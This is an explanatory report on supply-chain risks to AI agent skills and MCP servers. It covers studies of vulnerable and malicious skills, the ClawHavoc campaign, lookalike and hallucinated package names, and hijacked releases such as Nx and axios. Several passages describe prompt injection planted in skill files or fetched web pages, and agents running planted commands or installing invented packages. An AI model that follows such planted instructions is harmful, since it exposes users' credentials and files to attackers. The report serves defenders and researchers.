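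Tests on newer models suggest that the problem persists. Duan, Tian and colleagues (*SkillAttack*, 2026) tried to make ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, misuse 100 popular ClawHub skills. They triggered harmful behaviour in 9% to 26% of the skills, depending on the model. These figures are not comparable with the 5% of skills in which planted content ran through the skill's own flaw, because this test counts attempted harm as success and gives the attacker much more control than a stranger who sends an email. The attacker writes the user's request and can revise it over several rounds.

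MCP servers have reachable flaws in their own code too. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang et al., 2026) searched 39,884 open-source server repositories for three types of flaw and had an agent try to trigger each candidate. The agent triggered 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities, 67 of which had received CVE numbers by publication. *VIPER-MCP* had no false alarms because it reported only flaws that its agent had triggered, compared with false-alarm rates of 24.6% and 43.1% for two existing tools.

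### Why another study found flaws in 26.1% of skills

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) gives a much larger figure, reporting at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of skills. The researchers collected skills from SkillsMP and another catalogue, skills.rest, in December 2025, and had 31,132 after removing duplicates, very short skills and skills not in English. Two scanners picked out 12,847 candidates, and a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, classified 8,126 of them as vulnerable.

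Liu and colleagues use "vulnerability" for deliberate attacks, careless mistakes and any pattern that could enable harm. Nearly half of the skills they flagged (12.8% of all skills) have only low-severity patterns, such as requests for broad permissions or packages listed without an exact version. Only 5.2% of all skills have a high-severity pattern. The ClawHub study would usually count a skill flagged only for packages without exact versions as clean, because an installer normally fetches the newest release.

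| What the researchers counted | Skills | Share of skills studied |
|---|---|---|
| Any of 14 risky patterns (Liu and colleagues) | 8,126 of 31,132 | 26.1% |
| Package version with a known flaw (Li and colleagues) | 1,555 of 48,682 | 3.2% |
| Flagged flaw in the skill's own code (Li and colleagues) | 848 of 48,682 | 1.7% |
| Confirmed flaw in the skill's own code (Li and colleagues) | 315 of 48,682 | 0.6% |
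| Reachable flaw in a package (Li and colleagues) | 47 of 48,682 | 0.1% |

Liu and colleagues tested their method's accuracy on 200 skills that two researchers had labelled by hand. Of these, 63 contained at least one risky pattern. The method found 52 of them, a recall of 82.5%, and raised 8 false alarms, a precision of 86.7% (52 ÷ 60).

This precision is much higher than the 37.1% in the ClawHub study, but the two figures measure different things. The labellers decided whether a risky pattern was present, while the ClawHub reviewers decided whether an attacker's input could reach a particular kind of flaw. A method can be very good at finding skills that read passwords but reveal little about which ones an attacker could exploit. In a smaller sample, the method flagged 67.4% of security-testing skills. The researchers reviewed 60 of the flagged skills and judged that about two thirds were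 behaving as security-testing tools should.

The paper also describes a pilot in which 18 of 25 skills behaved harmfully when run, as the scan had predicted. The 25 were high-severity cases in which the method was most confident, so they do not represent the other flagged skills. The pilot is also hard to evaluate because the paper states elsewhere that the researchers ran no skills.

Reviewers' answers also depend on how broadly they define a real problem. In *SkillSecurer* (2026), a scanner flagged 45 of 130 probably harmless skills. Most reviewers upheld 74 of its 87 findings as security weaknesses, although none pointed to an intentional attack. Scanners also disagree with one another. In *After the Party* (2026), at least one of three scanners flagged 24,148 of 61,990 ClawHub listings, but all three flagged only 446.

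### Which alerts registries should handle first

Li and colleagues conclude that registries should rank alerts about a skill's own code above alerts about its dependencies. Their data support this for a reviewer with limited time, who would find a reachable flaw in about 37 of 100 skills flagged for their own code, but in only about 3 of 100 flagged for their dependencies. The own-code flaws are also more serious on average, because all of them could let an attacker run commands or code.

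Dependency alerts are often irrelevant in ordinary software too. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, checked 113 alerts from 16 open-source projects by hand and confirmed only 9. Checking whether each project used the vulnerable function cut the list to 42 alerts and kept all 9 real ones.

The practical gap may be smaller than 37 to 3. Only 14% of the confirmed own-code flaws worked in the live test, and Li and colleagues did not run that test on the 47 reachable package flaws. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) identified 24 MCP flaws in CVE records, mostly command injection, path traversal and other ways to run code remotely. These records don't show the size of the gap either, because a flaw in a package is normally listed under the package's own name, so a search for MCP flaws will mostly find flaws in MCP software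 itself.

Some package flaws deserve a high rank. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (2026) identified 39 Python packages that include a library written in another language and can reach a vulnerable function in it. For each package, the researchers wrote a short program that reached the function through the package's normal interface. A scanner that checks only Python package versions could miss these flaws.

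Flaws can also arise from the way skills interact. According to *Scan Before You Install* (2026), an attacker who controls content the agent reads may get it to combine the actions of two skills and leak data, without altering either skill. Ranking each skill separately would miss this risk.

Location is therefore a useful first filter, but reachability is the better rule, which Li and colleagues also recommend. Ranking by reachability would put Dana's PDF flaw near the top and an own-code flaw in an unused test file near the bottom. Neither ranking addresses the most common outcome in the live test, in which the agent's shell ran the planted content, and only the makers of agent frameworks can fix that.

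### The case for fixing unreachable flaws

A verdict of "unreachable" can be wrong. In *When Static Reachability Says No*, Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026) used a tool that maps which functions in a piece of software call which others. They then ran two Python programs to see whether the functions the tool had marked unreachable would run.

| Program | Functions marked unreachable | Of these, functions that ran |
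|---|---|---|
| asciinema, which records terminal sessions | 123 | 113 |
| Sublist3r, which searches for a website's subdomains | 24 | 19 |

All five security findings that the tool marked as unreachable were in functions that ran. A few missed connections caused most of the errors, because each one makes everything beyond it look unreachable. These two programs are close to a worst case, because Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski chose programs on which two existing maps disagreed. For the ClawHub verdicts, people read the code, and a second reviewer agreed on 49 of 50 sampled skills, though reviewers can also miss an indirect call.

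A correct verdict that a skill does not use a vulnerable function can become outdated. The author may later start using that function. Installing the skill may also put the old package in an environment that other skills share, and one of them may use the function. An agent can also write its own short script using any package it finds on the machine. The ClawHub review did not cover such scripts because it examined only code that authors had published.

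Proving that a flaw is unreachable can also take more work than fixing it. Zhou and colleagues note that most advisories do not name the vulnerable function in a form that software can read. The Go programming language's database is an exception, and an automated check there reduced 121 alerts to 31. For ClawHub, Li and colleagues spent about two person-months on labelling, which also covered other kinds of flaw. When a fixed version exists, changing one version number and checking that the skill still works may take minutes.

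Fixing every known vulnerability can also cause problems. An upgrade can break a skill, and authors who receive many irrelevant alerts may start to ignore the important ones. Li and colleagues therefore advise registries not to alert a skill's author about packages that the skill never loads or needs only for development.

That advice reduces the number of alerts but leaves the old packages in place. About three quarters of the 21,012 combinations involve packages that the skill does not load when it runs, so its author could delete them from the package list. Deleting these packages would usually carry less risk than upgrading them, and they could not become reachable later.

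## Lookalike and invented names

A misleading name can lead users to install software they did not mean to install. Most registries let anyone claim an unclaimed name, so attackers look for names that people or agents are likely to request by mistake.

Suppose Dana's skill is called invoice-reader. Someone who publishes "invoice-raeder" will reach people who mistype the name, a trick called typosquatting. Adding a plausible word, as in "invoice-reader-pro", works without a typing error because people may mistake the copy for a new version by Dana.

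An attacker can also use a trusted publisher's name. On npm and ClawHub, a package name can begin with a scope, a prefix such as @dana/ that is supposed to show who published the package. If the registry doesn't check that the publisher controls the scope, a stranger can publish packages under @dana/.

Slopsquatting exploits language models' tendency to sometimes include nonexistent packages in the code they generate. An attacker who registers one of those package names can reach anyone who installs the package on the model's suggestion.

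### When an agent chooses the name

A person who installs a package has at least a chance to notice a wrong name, though often a poor one. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, describes following the official instructions for a database tool in 2025 and finding that they named a package nobody had registered. If somebody had registered it, the installer would have shown only the name and version before asking whether to proceed, and Eriksen would have agreed.

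An agent allowed to run commands without asking skips even that step. It picks the name, installs the package and runs it with the user's permissions. Because many people use the same models, the same wrong name can turn up on many machines.

Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, gave six models only a project's name and asked for the command to copy its GitHub repository. For ten popular repositories created in 2025, the models named the wrong owner 92.4% of the time. For five famous older ones, which the models had probably seen in training, they did so 0.9% of the time. In 27% of the answers about recent repositories, the owner did not exist on GitHub, so anyone could have registered the account.

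In tests, the coding agent Cursor CLI got 93.4% of repositories right when it searched the web first and 0.9% when it did not, but it skipped the search about a third of the time. With the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent was always right when it searched and always wrong when it didn't, so differences between models do not explain the gap.

Spira and colleagues also asked OpenClaw to install 14 ClawHub skills, ten times each. In 127 of the 140 attempts, it settled on an unregistered name. ClawHub gives each skill a display name and a separate install identifier, and the agent often guessed the identifier from the display name. The researchers looked for skills with names likely to cause this mistake, so the rate doesn't apply to the whole catalogue, but one of the 14 was ClawHub's second most downloaded skill.

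The researchers then registered one such name and published harmless test instructions under it. OpenClaw and two related assistants fetched the skill and carried out the instructions in 40% to 100% of trials, depending on the model and the test.

### A fake ClawHub tool

In early February 2026, a skill named "clawhub" appeared on ClawHub and posed as the official command-line tool for managing skills. It told users to install extra software, which was malware. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports that the skill had 7,743 downloads when the security company found it on 2 February. Other attackers were active on ClawHub at the time, including those behind the ClawHavoc campaign. According to Unit 42, researchers found 341 malicious skills in that campaign.

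ClawHub removed the fake tool on 3 February. Later that day Snyk found a renamed copy, which had gained nearly 100 installations by the time Snyk published its warning.

Neither number measures how many computers the malware infected. Downloading the skill did no harm until a user or agent followed its installation instructions, and Snyk does not estimate how many did. The case shows the limits of removing one listing at a time. Reserving the name "clawhub" would have blocked the original, but blocking the copy would also have required a check for similar names.

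### Plugins under ClawHub's own prefixes

In June 2026 the security firm Manifold Security found 23 plugins whose names began with @openclaw/ or @clawhub/ but whose owners had no connection to either. All 23 could run code, and HEAL Security notes that several could take sensitive actions, such as making payments or exporting an agent's settings. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that ClawHub listed 1,508 plugins at the time, 557 of them with a prefix.

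Manifold reviewed the 23 by hand and found no malicious code. Some publishers may have thought the prefix meant "made for OpenClaw". But an attacker could have used the same gap to make malware look official.

ClawHub's documentation already required a plugin's prefix to match its owner, but the registry did not enforce this consistently. Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* explains that the official prefixes were not reserved for every package already published.

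Manifold reported the problem on 17 June. DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, an AI-written Chinese news brief, says ClawHub tightened its control of prefixes the same day. By 19 June ClawHub had unlisted all 23 plugins and opened a process for name disputes, according to HEAL Security.

Under the current rules in OpenClaw's *Publishing*, ClawHub rejects a plugin if its prefix does not match the publishing owner, and a plugin with a prefix can be transferred only to the owner of that prefix. Publishers also cannot label their own skills "official", "verified" or "trusted".

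OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims* describes a process for cases that this rule does not settle. A company or project whose name someone else holds files a public request with evidence, such as control of the matching GitHub organisation or npm prefix. ClawHub's staff can reserve, transfer or rename the disputed name, hide the listing, or decline the request.

The prefix rule works automatically, whereas a claim depends on the rightful owner noticing the problem. The rule covers only plugins, so it would not have stopped the fake "clawhub" skill.

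### MCP servers that a stranger could take over

A familiar name can also pass to a new owner. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 MCP servers from six registries in June and July 2025, shortly before the MCP project opened its own registry. Two of them, npm and Smithery, store the servers' files, while the other four (mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP) mostly link to GitHub.

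The researchers checked whether the GitHub account behind each link in those four registries still existed. GitHub releases a deleted account's name after 90 days. A stranger who registers it can recreate the old repository, and the registry's entry will then lead to the new repository. If a developer renames an account, GitHub redirects the old links until somebody takes the old name and recreates the repository.

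| What Li and Gao found | Number |
|---|---|
| Broken links in the four link-based registries | 1,379 |
| Broken links whose GitHub account name was free to register | 212 |
| Working links that relied on an old account name that was free to register | 304 |
| Groups of npm packages whose names differ only in an added term such as "mcp" | 408 |
| Servers with a flaw in their code | 833 |
| Servers with suspicious tool descriptions | 18 |

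The 212 and 304 hijackable entries together make up about 1% of the 52,539 in the four registries. Some servers appear in more than one registry, so the number of distinct servers is probably smaller. Li and Gao did not register any of the accounts, so they did not confirm that GitHub would allow each takeover. They do not report any entry that an attacker had already hijacked.

They also found nine GitHub access tokens that server owners had pasted into setup examples on mcp.so. Five still worked, and each could have let a stranger alter its owner's servers. When the researchers checked again after reporting the problem, they found only one token, which had expired.

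In 80.6% of the 408 groups of similar names, the packages came from different developers. Two people can honestly build servers for the same service, so these groups show how easily users could confuse servers, not how many publishers intended to confuse them.

The 833 and 18 come from MCPInspect, a tool that Li and Gao built to scan servers' code and tool descriptions. They checked 41 of the flagged servers from mcp.so by hand and found that 37 had a real flaw. The flaws are mostly coding mistakes, such as code injection, and are unrelated to names. The study's percentages imply that the tool could analyse about 31,000 entries, so about 2.7% were vulnerable.

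Most of the 18 servers with suspicious descriptions were attack demonstrations. Five appeared to be ordinary servers whose descriptions contained instructions for the model to use another tool by name, which could make an agent call the wrong tool.

### How often models invent package names

The best-known measurements of invented names come from a 2025 study of 16 models by Spracklen and colleagues. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The often repeated claim that nearly one in five packages named by AI does not exist also comes from this study, and is an average across models from 2023 and 2024.

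Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same programming questions to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. The share of invented names ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. The only open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was at 4.8%, so the gap between open and commercial models had closed among these leading models, although commercial models had barely improved.

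Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave rates about a quarter higher because they counted some real names as invented. Some of these names were correct in the code but differed from the name used to install the package, and others belonged to packages too new for the list Churilov first used. The November version checked every name against the live registries.

The true rate for agents could be higher or lower. The models may have seen the 2025 questions in training, which would make their results look better. They also answered without looking anything up, while an agent can search first. Newer models have since replaced some of the five.

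All five models invented the same 104 names. An attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' models. Few people seem to be trying this. Of the 2,282 invented names, 25 (1.1%) had new owners about six months later, and one of those packages contained malware.

Churilov's list of shared names was public by mistake from 30 April to 7 November. One of the 104 names on the final list was registered, about the same rate as for unpublished names. The groups were so small that the comparison could detect only a large effect of publication.

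Researchers also register names to protect them, so a registration does not prove bad intent. OpenSourceMalware reports that 25% to 41% of the malicious packages added to the OSV database between October 2024 and January 2025 came from researchers seeking bug bounties.

### From an invented name to an installation

Skills can spread an invented name long after a model first produced it. The npm package react-codeshift did not exist until Eriksen registered it in January 2026, but by then 237 GitHub repositories referred to it. Aikido traced the name to one commit of 47 AI-written skills, in which a model had apparently merged the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. People then copied and translated the skills without checking the name. Eriksen reports in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that agents began to download the empty package soon after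 he published it.

Agents also install unclaimed names they find in documentation. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers found such names in files written for AI agents on 120 web domains. After the researchers registered one, a Fortune 500 company's coding agent contacted their server in under an hour, according to The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026).

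These packages were the researchers' own. *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026) gives a second-hand account of a real attack that failed. A coding agent invented a package name and recommended it to an engineer at the software firm Softjourn, but an attacker had already published malware under that name. The engineer looked at the package's source page, saw that the project was only days old and had almost no downloads, and stopped.

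OpenSourceMalware describes another package with an invented name that was still on npm after 168,000 downloads, even though someone had reported it. Automated systems also download packages, so the download figure is not a count of victims. None of these cases includes a confirmed theft or a measured loss.

### What the defences achieve

**Verified namespaces** reserve a prefix for its owner, so on npm only an organisation's members can publish under its prefix. Four of the 16 npm names that all five models invented began with a prefix owned by the Ember project, so no outsider could register them. PyPI has no such prefixes. Even on npm, the protection does not cover packages without a prefix.

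**Reserved names** protect more of PyPI. PyPI bans certain names and treats spellings that differ only in capitals or punctuation as the same. Its security team told Churilov that these rules left 41 names on the original list open to registration. The list had 109 PyPI names by Churilov's first count and 121 by a later one, so roughly two thirds could not be registered. A few of those were unavailable because they already belonged to real packages.

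Registries can also reserve a name after removing malware published under it. At least 23 of the names that the models suggested had once hosted malware. npm had replaced 13 of those packages with its own placeholder, which stops another attacker from taking the name.

**Similarity checks** compare a new name with existing ones. They work best against typosquatting, but 54 of the 104 shared names were also one character away from a registered package. Allowing two changes would match 81 of the 104, but would also flag many legitimate packages, because npm has about 4.2 million names and PyPI 857,000.

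**Existence checks** confirm that a package is in the registry before an agent installs it. They add little, because installing a missing package fails anyway, and the check passes as soon as an attacker registers the name. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) looked up four names that a recent paper had given as examples of invented packages and found all four on PyPI. One was tabula, which models suggest for extracting tables from PDFs, but the package with that name formats text tables and was last updated in 2012. The correct package for PDFs is tabula-py.

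It is more useful to check whether the package is the intended one. The agent can follow the link from the project's own website, then compare the package's publisher, age and purpose with what the task needs. If the project already has a lock file, the agent can install from that and ask a person before adding any new package.

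## Malicious skills and hijacked releases

A new malicious skill starts with no users, so its publisher has to attract them, often with a misleading name. A hijacked release is one that an attacker publishes after taking over an existing project. It reaches people who already trust the software, and some of their tools may install it automatically.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

ClawHavoc, the best-known campaign of malicious skills, became public in early February 2026. Koi (2026), a security vendor, audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 malicious. It attributed 335 of these to ClawHavoc because they used nearly identical methods.

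The attackers offered skills that people were likely to search for. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities, 51 finance and social media tools, and 29 skills whose names resembled that of ClawHub's own tool. The instructions listed an extra program as a requirement, and that program was malware that could steal saved passwords, browser data, files and cryptocurrency wallets.

Of the other six skills, two gave an outsider control of the computer and one sent the agent's stored access keys to an attacker. The remaining three used the same internet address as the main campaign, so the same group may be responsible for them too.

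Koi sells software that screens extensions, and its report promotes a free checking tool, but its main finding has outside support. According to Unit 42, the security company Trend Micro separately confirmed that skills on ClawHub were spreading the same password-stealing program.

### Why the totals differ

Koi kept scanning as ClawHub grew, and by 16 February it had found 824 malicious skills in a catalogue of more than 10,700. The count had more than doubled in about two weeks, while the malicious share of the catalogue had fallen from 12% to under 8%. The actual share that day was probably lower still, because the 824 include the original 341, many of which ClawHub had presumably removed by then.

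Other vendors give different figures. Unit 42 cites Bitdefender's estimate that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the first few weeks carried malware. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites a total of 1,184 skills from the vendor Antiy. Antiy's figure covers everything the attackers uploaded, so it too probably includes skills that were no longer available.

The number of malicious skills reported depends even more on the definition of "malicious" than on the date. In a technical report, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) at Snyk, a security vendor, examined 3,984 skills that ClawHub had hosted up to 3 February. Their scanner raised a critical alert for 534 skills (13.4%), and they confirmed 76 as malicious by hand. They did not have time to review every alert, so 76 is a minimum. Koi's count of 341, from about the same date, falls between the two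 numbers.

The study found 1,467 skills with a security issue, which could be as minor as careless handling of a password. Snyk (2026) announced the study under a headline that mentioned 1,467 "malicious payloads".

Counting rules also affect the totals. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues count a skill once, however many versions it has, but count it again if someone republishes it under a new name or account. An attacker who uploads the same malware under 30 names therefore adds 30 to the total.

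### Testing skills by running them

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran suspicious skills to see what they did. Their study, *Do Not Mention This to the User*, appeared at the USENIX Security conference. It covers 98,380 skills collected in January 2026, 73,193 from SkillsMP and the rest from skills.rest, but none from ClawHub.

A search for risky code and instructions picked out 4,287 candidates. The researchers ran each one several times in an isolated environment containing fake passwords and keys, and recorded any attempt to steal or send data. Of these, 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers reviewed them all and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. Most of the others were legitimate tools, such as programs for security testing.

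*Agent Skills in the Wild* reported 26.1% for the same two catalogues, about 160 times as high, largely because it counts any risky pattern.

The true number of malicious skills is probably higher than 157. The test stopped after 60 seconds, and nobody ran the 94,093 skills that the first search had cleared. The researchers rechecked 413 of the 4,130 rejected candidates and found that 1.9% were missed attacks. At that rate, the rejected group would contain about 80 attacks in total. Another 93.2% of the rechecked candidates had features that the test had not triggered, and some of those may be harmful.

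The 0.16% is still far below Koi's 12%. Attackers had flooded ClawHub, where they can upload skills directly, while SkillsMP gathers skills from all over GitHub. The January collection also predates the reports of ClawHavoc.

### Where the harmful parts were

Theft was the most common aim. Liu and colleagues found that 107 of the 157 skills tried to obtain passwords or access keys. One email skill secretly copied every message to an attacker. Another skill copied a legitimate presentation skill almost exactly but also sent the user's files to an outside server.

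The researchers labelled 632 harmful features in the 157 skills. Of these, 532 (84.2%) were in SKILL.md, 8.5% were in scripts, and most of the rest were in settings files. A reviewer who read only the scripts would miss most of the evidence.

The 84.2% is a share of features, not of skills, and it depends heavily on one publisher, whose skills contain 370 of the 632 features. Even if all 370 were in SKILL.md, 162 of the other 262 (62%) would be there too, so the finding doesn't come from that publisher alone.

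Only 209 of the 632 harmful features are attempts to manipulate the model, for example by overriding the user's instructions. SKILL.md contains 532 of the features, so at least 323 of those must be of other kinds, such as ordinary commands that download and run a program.

Studies disagree on how common prompt injection is in malicious skills. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at Snyk found it in 91% of their 76 confirmed cases, while Guo and colleagues report that it was nearly absent from the 703 malicious skills they collected. Differing definitions probably explain much of the gap. The Snyk team includes any deceptive instruction outside a skill's stated purpose, which could cover a request to install a fake program. Guo and colleagues mostly class such requests as fake dependencies.

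### A few publishers account for most cases

| Study | Malicious skills | Largest source |
|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 341 | 335 (98%) from one campaign |
| Guo and colleagues | 703 | 81% from two accounts |
| Liu and colleagues | 157 | 85 (54%) from one publisher |

The publisher in the last row used one template to imitate 85 brands, from banks to healthcare companies. Without those 85 skills, the malicious share of the collection would fall from 0.16% to 0.07%.

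Guo and colleagues gathered their 703 skills from public registries and sharing platforms. Of these, 86.3% list a fake program as a requirement, often under a variant of the name "openclaw-agent". ClawHavoc used that name too, so many of the 703 probably belong to the same campaign. Adding together the totals from different studies would therefore count many skills twice.

The share of malicious skills in a catalogue mostly reflects how many copies a few attackers uploaded. It does not measure a user's chance of installing one, because people choose some skills far more often than others. This concentration helps registries, since finding one large publisher can lead them to dozens or hundreds of listings. But attackers can open new accounts, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues saw malicious skills return this way.

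### Skills that turned malicious later

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a July 2026 campaign against users of two popular AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use. On 2 July an attacker copied Paperclip's repository to GitHub under a similar name. By 5 July the copied skills were on skills.sh, identical to the originals. On 11 July the attacker added instructions that could lead an agent to run a program that stole passwords, access keys and cloud credentials.

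The same attacker also published two harmful packages on PyPI. Other researchers spotted one in under two hours and the second within an hour. The altered skills stayed on skills.sh for 22 days, until Zenity Labs, the research arm of a security vendor, reported them. Vercel and GitHub then removed them within 12 hours.

By that time, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the group of skills. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported the figure under a headline about victims, but Zenity Labs does not know how many people the campaign harmed.

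The number of victims could be far lower than 1.7 million. That figure adds up the installs of several skills from one repository, some with counts of nearly 300,000 each. If people installed these skills together, the number of separate installations would be closer to 300,000. One person may also install a skill on several machines, and some people installed the skills before 11 July, while they were still clean. The new instructions applied mostly when somebody wanted to set up Paperclip.

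The count may also miss some people. Zenity Labs warns that copies of the instructions may remain in other repositories, and installations from those copies would not appear under the original listing.

Download counts are also poor evidence that a skill is safe, because attackers can inflate them. Zenity (2026) reports another malicious skill that gained more than 250,000 installs over several months and reached a registry's top 150. Zenity's announcement introduced its scanning service, and The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* points out the company's commercial interest.

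Something similar had happened in September 2025 with postmark-mcp, an MCP server on npm that let agents send email through the service Postmark. Its publisher had no connection to Postmark. The first 15 versions behaved normally, but the next, released by the same publisher rather than a hijacker, sent the publisher a hidden copy of every email. A security firm noticed the change about a week later, and the publisher then deleted the package, which had about 1,500 downloads a week.

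A more recent campaign, TrojanPony, combined fake skills with stolen access to developers' repositories. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) summarises findings by the vendor AIR Security that, since July, an attacker had published "improved" copies of popular coding skills that installed a password stealer on Windows. The original account is gone, but on 26 November AIR Security still counted 487 public repositories with the malware. Of these, 413 were forks, and many of their owners may never have run the skill. Another 20 belonged to real developers, and the attacker had used a stolen GitHub token to add the malware. Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* reports that one copy was still on skills.sh after passing three security scans.

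### Hijacked releases of Nx, Cline and axios

Attackers have also taken over established packages that agents and their developers use.

| Software | Date | Harmful release | Time available | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nx, a programming tool | 26 August 2025 | Stole passwords and access keys | Four to five hours | Over 4 million a week, all versions |
| Cline, a coding agent | 17 February 2026 | Also installed OpenClaw | About eight hours | About 4,000 of the altered version |
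| axios, a package for web requests | 31 March 2026 | Gave an outsider control of the computer | Under three hours | Over 100 million a week, all versions |

**Nx.** Attackers exploited a flaw in Nx's automated build process to steal its npm publishing token. Users noticed odd behaviour and reported it on GitHub about two hours after the first harmful release. The malware posted what it stole in public repositories under the victims' own accounts, where researchers counted more than 2,000 separate passwords, keys and tokens. That count is much better evidence of harm than the number of downloads.

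An attacker used a stolen publishing token to release a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, legitimate software that users had not asked for. Security researchers flagged the release the same day, and Cline replaced it. A researcher had publicly described the weakness in Cline's release process eight days before the release. Cline had tried to cancel the exposed token but cancelled the wrong one.

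The attackers took over an axios maintainer's npm account and released two harmful versions of the package. Automated scanners at security firms flagged them soon after publication. At 100 million downloads a week, axios would average about 1.8 million downloads in three hours. Most of these were probably older, safe versions, because lock files and local copies keep many projects from fetching the newest release. Many users of agent skills may not know they have axios, since nearly all the skills that need it inherit it from another skill.

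### How one hijack leads to another

Stolen credentials often give attackers a way into the next piece of software. In March 2026, attackers compromised Trivy, a security scanner that many projects run automatically. PyPI (2026) explains that this exposed a token, and that harmful releases of two Python packages, LiteLLM and telnyx, followed. LiteLLM connects programs to many language models, and telnyx is for phone and messaging services. The harmful releases stole credentials and files from anyone who installed them.

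Trend Micro attributes these attacks to a group called TeamPCP and dates them to 19–27 March. From 15 April, a ransomware group published data about victims whose credentials TeamPCP had apparently stolen. A release that was available only briefly can therefore cause damage for weeks, unless everyone who installed it replaces their passwords and keys.

In May an attack on TanStack, a set of libraries for web development, spread to AI software. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* lists harmful releases of Mistral AI's developer packages and of Guardrails AI, which checks the output of language models. It also lists 65 packages from the automation company UiPath, including tools for building agents. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, press reports link credentials stolen in this attack to a harmful version of Nx Console, an extension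 for code editors, released on 18 May. It was the second hijacked release that Nx's users had faced in nine months.

In the second half of the year, attackers turned to software made for agents. On 23 September they hijacked MemOS, a library that gives agents a long-term memory, along with its OpenClaw plugin. 林 (2026), in *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵*, reports that the attackers released harmful versions over about three and a half hours. These versions stole access keys for services such as GitHub, Amazon's cloud and Slack. The plugin also sent the attackers the text of users' requests to their agents, so any private information in those requests remains exposed even after users replace their keys. The malware was apparently designed to spread to other packages, though researchers had not seen it do so by 26 September.

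In November attackers hijacked agent-framework, Microsoft's official Python package for building agents, and released two malicious versions 33 minutes apart (Aikido, *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*). Socket's *Microsoft’s agent-framework PyPI package Compromised with Credential Stealer* (2026) identifies them as 1.26.1 and 1.26.2. Both stole credentials for Microsoft's Azure cloud and for GitHub Actions, a service that many projects use to build and publish their software. An infected build system could therefore let the attackers release malicious versions of other projects too.

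## Changes after review, and version pinning

A review of a skill or server covers only what existed at the time. Suppose Omar's employer reviews version 1.4 of Dana's invoice skill, finds nothing wrong and lets its staff use it. Dana, or somebody who has taken over her account, can then publish version 1.5, which staff get the next time they update. If the skill looks up exchange rates through a remote MCP server, the operator can change the server's code or address without changing any file in the skill. And if SKILL.md tells the agent to read a web page each time the skill runs, whoever controls that page can change the instructions the agent reads there.

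In June 2026 the security firm AIR demonstrated the web page problem with a harmless skill, changing the outside content after the skill had passed every scanner the firm tried. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports AIR's own figure of about 26,000 agents reached.

A plugin's code can change without anyone publishing a new version. Red Hat (2026) warns that people who reinstall a Claude Code plugin without pinning a version get whatever is on the repository's main branch at that moment. A harmful change on that branch reaches everyone who installs the plugin this way while the change remains there.

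### How often MCP servers change

The official MCP registry keeps a history of its entries, so researchers can measure how often they change. Kraishan collected all 72,606 version records in August 2026. Of the 21,643 servers, 8,900 had published more than one version. Kraishan compared each version with the next on the three things the registry records: the server's description, the packages that contain its code, and its remote addresses.

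| What changed between versions | Share of the 8,900 servers |
|---|---|
| Any of the three | 51.1% |
| The description or destination, but no identifier ("silent" change) | 40.6% |
| The description | 36.4% |
| Something new appeared beside the old | 21.0% |
| A package or address disappeared | 15.7% |
| The remote address moved to another host | 4.2% |

A server can appear in several rows. The 40.6% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because Kraishan counts every rewritten description as a silent change, whether the new wording corrects a spelling mistake or steers a model towards a different tool. About 90% of the servers with a silent change had a rewritten description.

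The 370 servers that moved to another host matter more. Each kept its name in the registry while its traffic went to a different machine, and the protocol has no way to tell people who had already installed it. An attacker who took over a server could redirect its traffic in the same way. Kraishan does not claim that any of the moves was malicious and writes that most were "surely routine migrations", such as a change of hosting company, but the registry's data cannot distinguish a migration from a takeover.

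The registry's 72,606 records also omit every server's tool definitions (the names, descriptions and inputs of the tools it offers), which are the part of a server that affects an agent most directly. A publisher can rewrite the text the model reads, or change what a tool does, without leaving a trace in the registry. The 51.1% figure therefore probably understates how many servers changed, by an unknown amount.

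Among servers that changed at all, half first changed on the day they appeared. That figure leaves out servers that never changed, so it does not support Kraishan's conclusion that the typical review at installation describes a server that had already changed the same day. Many first-day changes are also probably publishers correcting a new listing before anyone has installed it. A company that reviews an established server needs to know how often such servers change in later months, which these medians do not show.

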